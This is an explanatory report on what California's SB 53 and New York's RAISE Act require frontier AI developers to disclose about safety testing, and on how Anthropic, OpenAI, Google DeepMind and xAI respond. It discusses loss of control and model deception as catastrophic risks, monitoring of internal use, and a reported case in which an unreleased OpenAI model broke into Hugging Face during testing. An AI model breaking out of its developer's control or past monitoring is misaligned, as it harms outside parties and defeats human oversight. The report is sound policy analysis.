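# What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to disclose about safety testing

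## The two laws, whom they cover and which risks they concern

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the first laws in the United States to make developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models publish how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws share most of their wording.

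Both laws require the largest developers to write and publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, and then to follow them. Neither law bans a model or sets a safety standard that a model must pass. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The major developers already published such documents voluntarily, but California's legislators made disclosure compulsory because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", according to the act's findings (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

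### Dates and legal status

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on the condition that lawmakers would rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Lawmakers rewrote the act through a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the legislature changes a bill after it is signed, as agreed with the governor. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

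The amendment, bill S8828, repealed the whole article in the December text and replaced it with a new one that follows California's act, often word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It also moved the starting date, which had been the ninetieth day after the act became law. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 may therefore describe provisions that New York has since repealed.

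The federal government opposes state laws of this kind. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Congress could also override these laws, but one proposal to do so, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in November 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). SB 53 includes a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Other states have joined California and New York, including Illinois, whose similar law, SB 315, starts in 2027.

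### Two tiers of developer

Both laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training after the original run counts towards the total. For example, a model whose original training run used 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill links the threshold to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

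A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with no sales of its own therefore counts as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds that amount. An independent frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027.

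Every frontier developer must publish some basic facts when it releases a model and report serious incidents. The duties related to safety testing and the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Polk explains in its summary of the New York act.

Neither statute names the companies it covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number under SB 53 at about five to eight. The most likely members of the upper tier are the five companies that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts among the world's top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. This is an inference, because Epoch AI, a research group, was estimating computing capacity and did not apply the legal tests. The inference is fairly safe for at least OpenAI and Anthropic, which Chip Dispatch's *New York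 Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names among the companies that must register in New York. Brookings also says that no current model reaches 10^26 operations. That is hard to reconcile with its own count, because the law covers only companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

Developers in the lower tier are harder to name. These would be developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have revenue of $500 million or less. Neither state requires them to register, and New York's planned public list will cover only large developers that have filed. The tier may be nearly empty, since few organisations other than well-funded start-ups could pay for training on this scale without large revenues.

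Coverage differs a little between the states. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit that probably excludes very few models sold across the country. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium. SB 53 has no such limits. California's thresholds could change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a given developer or model is covered.

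### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The assessments that large developers have to summarise concern catastrophic risk, and the two laws define it identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses of more than $1 billion. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

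- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would, if a human had done the same, be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out many harms that people worry about. Harms do not add up across incidents, so ten thousand separate frauds committed with a model's help would not meet the threshold, however much money the victims lost in total. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. A developer could therefore find that its model makes a skilled human hacker much faster and still conclude that the finding falls outside the definition. For evading control, the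 only further condition is the threshold of harm. The Wiley Rein alert adds another, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but in the statute those words are part of the definition of a critical safety incident.

Both laws also exclude risks from three sources. The first is information that a model outputs, if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the laws' term for a general-purpose model of any size). The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

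The exclusion for public information narrows what a test must establish. A model might correctly answer 90 of 100 questions about handling a dangerous virus. If the answers are all in textbooks and journals, the risk from that information is outside the definition, and the score is little evidence of catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The developer needs to find out what the model adds. It could, for example, give one group of people the model and another group only a search engine and a library, and compare how far each gets with a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Without the comparison group, the developer can't tell how much of the first group's success is due to the model.

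If a model pieced together a plan from forty scattered public papers, it is unclear whether the plan itself would count as publicly available in "substantially similar form". A developer cannot point to a rival's chatbot as the public source.

### Capability evaluations and elicitation

Developers use capability evaluations to try to find out whether a model could do any of these things. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, such as find a flaw in software and break in through it. The tester gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes successfully. The developer then compares the result with a threshold, above which it treats the model as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

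A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort a tester puts into drawing out the model's full ability by trying different prompts, supplying tools such as a web browser, allowing repeated attempts, or giving the model extra training on similar tasks. Repeated attempts alone can change the result a lot. If a model breaks into a test system on 5% of its tries, a tester who allows one try will report a success rate of 5%. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and with fifty it is about 92%. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in has worked, and can keep trying, has a chance of success closer to 92%.

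Safeguards can also lower a score. Developers train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who uses the released version may record a failure on a task the model is able to do. Someone who later finds a way around the refusals could still use that ability.

A model that succeeds at a task in a capability evaluation can do that task. A failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the model might succeed under different conditions. To tell whether a low score reflects an incapable model or an inadequate test, readers need to know which version of the model the tester used, whether the safeguards were on, what tools and how many attempts the model had, how large the computing budget was, and what the comparison group was.

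Gluck observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, that neither law explicitly mandates any specific test. The laws also barely address elicitation. Both use the word "elicit" only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes deceptive behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke.

### Who receives the disclosures

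In California, confidential filings go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). New York's counterpart is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which administers the RAISE Act within the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on 10 November. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, can sue under the RAISE Act, and on 17 November 2026 she announced a unit that will lead its enforcement.

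Much of what these offices receive concerns critical safety incidents. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, as well as death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or their alteration or theft. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

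The offices also receive summaries of assessments of internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company. Under both statutes, developers send these summaries to the state in confidence, though Gluck lists them among the contents of the public transparency report. A developer must publish that report only when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so a model kept in-house requires no report.

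| Disclosure | Who owes it | To whom | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The public, on the developer's website | At all times; review at least yearly; new version within 30 days of a material change | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report: basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | The public, on the developer's website | No later than deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions |
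| Transparency report: summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement | Large frontier developers | The public, on the developer's website | Same as above | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | OES; DIGIT | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (in New York, DIGIT must agree to it) | No |
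| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | OES; DIGIT | California: within 15 days of discovery. New York: within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | No; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 (California) and 2028 (New York) |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | No duty to publish |
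| Disclosure statement: identity, addresses, owners and contacts | Large frontier developers, New York only | DIGIT | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renewal every two years or after a material change | DIGIT publishes a list of those who have filed |

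## The published safety framework

Both laws define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework doesn't call for a certain kind of test, the developer may never have to mention one.

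### The ten topics

The two laws list the same ten topics in almost the same words. According to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
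3. applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has modified a model enough to owe a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
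8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running internal governance that ensures staff carry out these processes
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Topics 2, 4, 5 and 10 bear most directly on testing.

Each developer chooses its own thresholds and may set several tiers. Developers often express thresholds in words, such as "the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon". Testers can't score a model directly against such a sentence, so the developer also needs a rule that connects it to test results. For example, the rule could specify how much better novices with the model must do on a harmless practice task than novices with a search engine. Anyone judging the tests needs to know both the threshold and the rule. Topic 2 covers "defining and assessing" thresholds,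 so a framework should include something about how the developer connects thresholds to test results. Neither law requires it to name the tests or the scores.

Topic 4 concerns the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". A developer might say that a month's trial by forty researchers is not extensive use, but it could hardly say the same of a model that writes code for the whole company. The developer decides how to classify cases in between. The laws also don't require a favourable review before a release. The developer must describe how the review fits into its decision, and then follow the process it described.

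The wording on third parties is just as open-ended. A developer must describe its approach to using them, but neither act requires it to hire any. A developer could address the topic by writing, "We consult outside experts when we think it useful."

The framework must cover internal use as a separate topic. A model can do damage before its release. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in 2026. The framework is the only public document in which either law requires developers to discuss internal use, because the periodic summaries of internal risk assessments go to the state in confidence.

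Topic 6 affects testing less directly. If a developer trains a released model for several more weeks on computer security exercises, whether the public gets a new report with new assessments depends first on how the developer's own framework defines "substantially modified".

### "Approaches" and "handles"

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Lawyers disagree about how much either wording demands. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the two laws "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks", but its summary of the New York duty includes "handles" and omits "in detail". The law firm ZwillGen considers even California's law demanding and warns that developers may have to update existing safety protocols to reach "the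 level of specificity mandated by SB 53", though California's text sets no such level. Ziosi and colleagues treat the amount of detail in frameworks as one of the design choices that California makes early in implementing the act.

It is doubtful that the two statutes impose identical duties. New York's legislature copied most of the list from California but changed these words, and courts often presume that a legislature means something by such a change. "Handles" also refers more clearly to what a developer does, whereas an "approach" may be only a general method or intention. Treating the duties as identical may still do little harm for a company's lawyers, since a detailed framework would satisfy both states.

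The table shows what the difference could amount to in practice. The sentences in the middle column are invented.

| Topic | A sentence that could pass as describing an approach | What a detailed account would probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "We compare models with capability thresholds, using evaluations and expert judgement." | Each threshold, the kinds of test behind it, the result that counts as reaching it, and who decides |
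| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | "Senior staff consider safety before major releases." | What evidence they see, who can stop a release, and how many users or what kinds of task make internal use extensive |
| Third parties | "We work with outside experts where appropriate." | When the developer calls them in, how it chooses them, what access they get, and what it does with their findings |
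| Internal use | "We monitor our own use of our models." | Which uses the monitoring covers, how often staff reassess the risk, and what happens after an alert |

New York's act doesn't define "in detail", so a developer could dispute any entry in the right-hand column. DIGIT has the power to make rules implementing the act and could use it to define the phrase.

Even on a strict reading, New York's wording requires detail only about procedures. If a developer lets its testers choose how many attempts a model gets at each task, it could describe its committees, tiers and approval steps over fifty pages without giving that number. It would have to disclose testing details only where it had fixed them in advance as part of its procedure.

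The difference could still matter in California. A developer that publishes one framework for both states has to write it to New York's standard, and California law then also requires the developer to keep any extra promises in that framework.

### The duty to comply and the rules on changes

Both statutes require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which makes the company's own rules legally binding. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to having an outside laboratory test every new model for biological risks before release. Neither law requires such a test, but if the developer releases a model without one, it has violated its framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

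The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that one strength of mandated transparency is that it holds developers to their safety commitments. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, accepts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that companies are legally bound but objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance".

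A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it can complete the review without changing anything.

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law defines "material", sets a standard for the justification, or lets the state reject the change. A developer could therefore justify dropping a test by saying that its competitors had stopped doing it and that it was delaying releases, even though many readers would consider that a poor reason.

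The statutes also don't settle which version of a framework a developer must follow during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a company's published framework rules out releasing models without outside testing, and its managers drop that rule on 1 March. They have until 31 March to publish the new version. If the company releases a model without outside testing on 10 March, the old promise is still on its website. The managers could argue that the new framework applied from the day they adopted it, and the attorney general could reply that a developer has to comply with the framework it has published.

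Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This fairly describes the 30-day rule, which still lets a developer abandon a commitment if it does so openly and gives a reason.

### Why a developer might prefer to be vague

An attorney general can check a developer's conduct against a precise promise. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model was due for full testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also accounts for better algorithms. If the last fully tested model stood at 2 × 10^26 operations, the next full test would be due at 8 × 10^26. If a rule like this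 were part of a legal framework, a training log showing 9 × 10^26 operations and no new test would be enough to prove a breach. A promise to test "at appropriate intervals" carries almost no such risk, so a cautious lawyer will recommend it, although the precise rule is far more useful to the public.

The ban on false statements may push in the same direction. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a 2025 forum post, one reader argued that the risk of liability for misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that the law requires companies to discuss it in frameworks and assessments, probably in enough detail for a penalty on bad-faith falsehoods to do more good than harm. The first reader answered that the incentive remains wherever the law requires nothing, as in interviews and blog posts. The same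 reasoning applies within a framework, since a developer must address the ten topics but takes on avoidable legal risk with anything it writes beyond that minimum.

A vague framework can, however, damage a company's credibility, because critics read these documents closely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about that company's 2025 safety policy, criticized the sections on safeguards for giving no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The Future of Life Institute compares companies' policies, so a business customer, a job applicant or a legislator can see which company has promised less. Despite its criticism, ARI credits SB 53 with letting outside experts examine and compare the frameworks.

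The rule on changes also reduces the risk of making precise promises. A developer that finds a promise unworkable can withdraw it, as long as it explains why and keeps the promise until then. The remaining risk is mostly that the developer will break a promise by accident or under time pressure.

The documents that companies have published since late 2025 suggest that reputational pressure works mainly outside the legal framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for the law and another that they call their own policy, and much of the change in 2026 has been to the company policies.

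### Anthropic

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations. It still has its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and which it calls its "voluntary safety policy". Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that where regulations exceed or differ from the policy, the company will address them "through separate documents".

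The duty to comply and the 30-day rule apply to the framework that a developer publishes under the statute, and Anthropic has said which of its documents that is. If Anthropic drops a promise it made only in its voluntary policy, it hasn't breached its framework. But both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, including in a voluntary policy.

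Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has changed a good deal. At the start of 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force. It committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The new policy lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger protection, alongside Anthropic's "planned mitigations" and its view of what the industry as a whole would need to do. These plans are a weaker commitment than the earlier one not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards.

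Anthropic (2026) explained the revision in a post on the same day, saying that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. One shortcoming was that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than the company expected, as quoted in AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. If a company cannot tell from its evaluations whether a model has crossed a threshold, a promise to stop at that threshold is hard to apply.

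*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously defends the change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". It also raises the concern that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The defence has force, but it also supports caution about what companies promise in legal frameworks. If the old promise had been in Anthropic's statutory document, the company would have had to keep it or publicly amend it, so its lawyers would have had good reason to leave it out.

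Other parts of the policy became stricter. Version 3.0 introduced risk reports every three to six months, in which Anthropic sets out threats, safeguards and its overall judgement of the risk. It also requires outside experts to review the reports under certain conditions, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*. On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request an external review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's changelog. GovAI cautions that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

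Anthropic's public summaries of its testing are looser than the fourfold rule of 2025. Its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, lists techniques that the company "may employ", including "systematic evaluations at defined intervals", but does not give the intervals. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 summary says that full evaluations covered "elicitation under attacker scenarios", meaning that testers tried to draw out what a real attacker could. Anthropic says in the hub that it has "worked with a variety of independent organizations", and names the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. That statement does not commit Anthropic to having any of them test the next model. In practice, the company has since gone further, and now describes a METR team as having "employee-like access".

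In December 2025 Anthropic described the legal framework as covering cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. The July 2026 summary adds harmful manipulation. Neither state's definition of catastrophic risk mentions manipulation, so the addition more likely stems from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which large developers often address in the same document.

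### OpenAI

OpenAI published its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI has two documents partly because they use different measures of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the statutory thresholds. An accident that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under both state laws but might fall outside the Preparedness Framework.

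OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Some tiers are fairly concrete. A model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The comparison group is therefore roughly people with the internet of 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. Comparing the model's users with people who already use last year's model would make each new model look nearly harmless.

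OpenAI discloses much less about how test results determine a model's tier. Before deployment, it runs evaluations with "pre-determined" levels of performance that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, but the framework doesn't state those levels. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider could therefore find it hard to show that OpenAI had misapplied its own threshold, even with the full test results. OpenAI does say that it has sometimes taken the cautious step of treating a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, but it gives this as an example of what it has done, not as a rule.

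OpenAI says it will "treat one-time capability elicitations in a frontier model as a lower-bound" on what the model can do. That is the right way to interpret a test result, but it doesn't commit the company to any particular amount of effort on elicitation. A tester could follow the framework whether they allowed one attempt or fifty.

OpenAI promises to evaluate covered models before deployment. After that, it may run lighter tests "from time to time", for example when it updates a model or has reason to think that the risk has changed. Every six months it will decide whether the report on its most capable models needs an update, but it doesn't have to run new tests first. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer.

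Under its legal framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which "may include independent third-party evaluators". In practice, OpenAI goes well beyond this. It says it has supported independent evaluations before deployment since GPT-4, and in November 2026 it announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Ending these arrangements would probably not breach the framework, because the word "may" does not commit OpenAI to using outside evaluators.

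The framework looks thinnest on internal use. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where they cover risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Topic 10 in the statutes is broader, covering catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with circumvention as one example. An employee could, for instance, misuse an unreleased model to plan an attack without the model circumventing oversight. The gap might be acceptable under California's wording, "approaches", but would be harder to defend under New York's "in detail". OpenAI's framework names the California and EU rules it is meant to satisfy but doesn't name the RAISE Act.

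The Hugging Face break-in exposed the same weakness in practice. Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of the break-in and its finding that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the policy's critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also made a new monitoring system compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system checks every token (a word or piece of a word), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to computing costs.

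In September OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company has tightened its practice considerably, but it announced these steps as changes to its own policy or as guidelines still in development. They will bind the company under state law only if it writes them into the legal framework.

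OpenAI dropped mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Its legal framework now includes harmful manipulation as a category, although OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers for the category, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

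OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also says (according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*) that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't rise. In a framework required by law, a clause like this would let a developer relax a safeguard without amending the document, because the document would already permit the change.

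### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centres on critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Future AGI, a vendor of AI evaluation tools, says in a 2026 comparison that the framework commits the company to a mitigation plan for each level "without committing the plan's contents in advance". If that is right, even a weak plan could satisfy the commitment. Future AGI also calls a promise to "take sufficient action" "hard to fail against". It describes the review as procedural and says that Google DeepMind gives the UK and US government institutes access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the details of a policy, but this one draws a useful distinction between specifying when a developer will act and specifying what it will do.

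The evidence on xAI, now part of SpaceX, is older and concerns safeguards more than tests. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI's model Grok 4 had narrow filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, and relied on standing instructions to the model for requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. Those measures belong under topic 3, mitigations. A description of the filters doesn't show whether anyone tested the model with them switched off.

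## The transparency report due when a model is released

The transparency report covers a single model, whereas a frontier AI framework describes a developer's procedures for all its models. The report is the only document in which either law requires a developer to publish anything about its safety test results. California and New York use the same wording for when the report is due and what it contains, so one report can serve both states.

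### Whether a report is due

A company can work out whether it owes a report by answering four questions:

1. Did it train a frontier model itself?
2. Is it making that model available to a third party?
3. Is it doing so mainly for some purpose other than developing or evaluating the model?
4. Is the model new, or a substantially modified version of an existing one?

It owes a report only if all four answers are yes.

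Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models don't have to disclose anything, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The same is probably true of a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and retrains it lightly. Both statutes define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the original developer's 10^26 operations don't seem to count toward the second company's total. That company could train the model for a few days to stop refusing requests and publish it without a report, even though it might be more dangerous than the original.

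Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That includes offering a chat app, selling API access to other companies, and releasing the model's weights for download. Neither law sets a minimum number of users, so a release to a single customer counts. A developer's own staff are not a third party, so internal use requires no report. The laws don't say whether another company in the same corporate group is a third party, so a developer that lets one run its model could argue that it hasn't deployed the model.

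Giving a model to outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it is not deployment. This exclusion makes sense because otherwise a developer would have to publish its report before an outside laboratory could test the model, which would be too early to include the laboratory's findings.

The exclusion is harder to apply to previews. Suppose a developer gives fifty companies early access to a model, and they use it in their daily work and send comments every week. The developer might say it is collecting feedback to improve the model, while the attorney general might say the companies are simply using it. The developer initially decides which purpose is primary, without needing anyone's approval.

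Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a small release could also lead to a nearly empty report. Google normally carries out a "critical capability assessment", its main check for dangerous abilities, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may skip this check for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance staff accept the remaining risk. The law requires no report if those testers are mainly evaluating the model, but if they are mainly using it, Google must publish one, even though it may not have done the assessment that would normally provide the contents.

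### Timing

A developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) paraphrases as "by the time they deploy". A developer that launches a model in the morning and posts the report that evening has missed the deadline.

The laws set no waiting period between the report and the launch, and no state office has to read the report first. A biologist who spots a serious flaw in the testing will therefore usually do so after the public has the model. The developer can still restrict access if the model runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

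Neither law requires a developer to update the report when it learns more. If a two-month study of biological risks is still running on release day, the developer can leave its findings out of the report and doesn't have to add them later unless it releases a substantially modified version of the model. OpenAI promises to update its reports on models subject to the European Union's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds.

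A wider release of the same model probably doesn't require a second report either. A developer could release a model to ten customers in March, with a report, and open it to everyone in June. Far more people could then misuse the model, but it would be neither new nor modified.

### Who decides when a model is "substantially modified"

Developers often retrain a model after its release, so the number of reports depends heavily on which updates count as substantial. Neither law defines "substantial", and both leave developers to set out in their frameworks how they decide.

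Google DeepMind treats an update as a substantial modification if the new version "has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes the improvement "could materially undermine the justification" for treating the model's risks as acceptable. To decide, staff compare versions after each round of later training. They look at features such as size and scores on general benchmarks, and they may run shorter versions of the company's tests for dangerous abilities.

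Both conditions have to hold, so a developer can make large changes to a model without publishing a report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update raises a model's success rate on hacking tasks from 30% to 45%, and Google's internal alarm level is 60%. Google could reasonably conclude that its safety argument still holds. The update would then not count as a substantial modification under Google's own test, and the public might never learn about the 45% success rate.

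The test also depends on what a model can do. An update that makes a model refuse fewer dangerous requests without changing its abilities might not meet the first condition. Loosening a separate filter that blocks such requests wouldn't change the model itself. Either step could give an ordinary user more help with dangerous requests.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, calls the new version an improvement but says that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". This fairly describes the two-part test, because the second condition depends on what the company believes. But Google does tell readers what its test is. Neither OpenAI's legal framework nor xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) uses the term "substantially modified". Both companies say they may run smaller evaluations when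 they release an updated model, but readers can't tell from either document which updates will lead to a new report in California.

This looks like a real omission. The statutes let developers choose their own criteria but require them to describe how they make the decision. xAI could not easily say that the requirement doesn't apply to its framework, because the December 2025 version of the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* states that it complies with SB 53.

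### The required contents

Every frontier developer, large or small, must include seven items in the report:

1. the developer's website
2. a way for a person to communicate with the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages it supports
5. the kinds of output it supports, such as text, images or sound
6. its intended uses
7. any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use

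A developer could fit all seven items into a short paragraph. None of them concerns safety testing, and the list omits the amount of computing power used in training, even though that amount determines whether the law covers the model.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its framework
2. the results of those assessments
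3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
4. other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model

The item on third parties requires very little. A developer that used no outside evaluators would only have to say so. If evaluators did take part, the developer doesn't have to name them, describe their access to the model or publish their conclusions. Neither law defines a third-party evaluator, so the term could cover both a government institute with full access for a month and a consultant who examined the finished product for an afternoon.

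The "other steps" could include a safety committee's approval of the release or the safeguards the developer applied. The developer has to provide only a summary of these steps, too.

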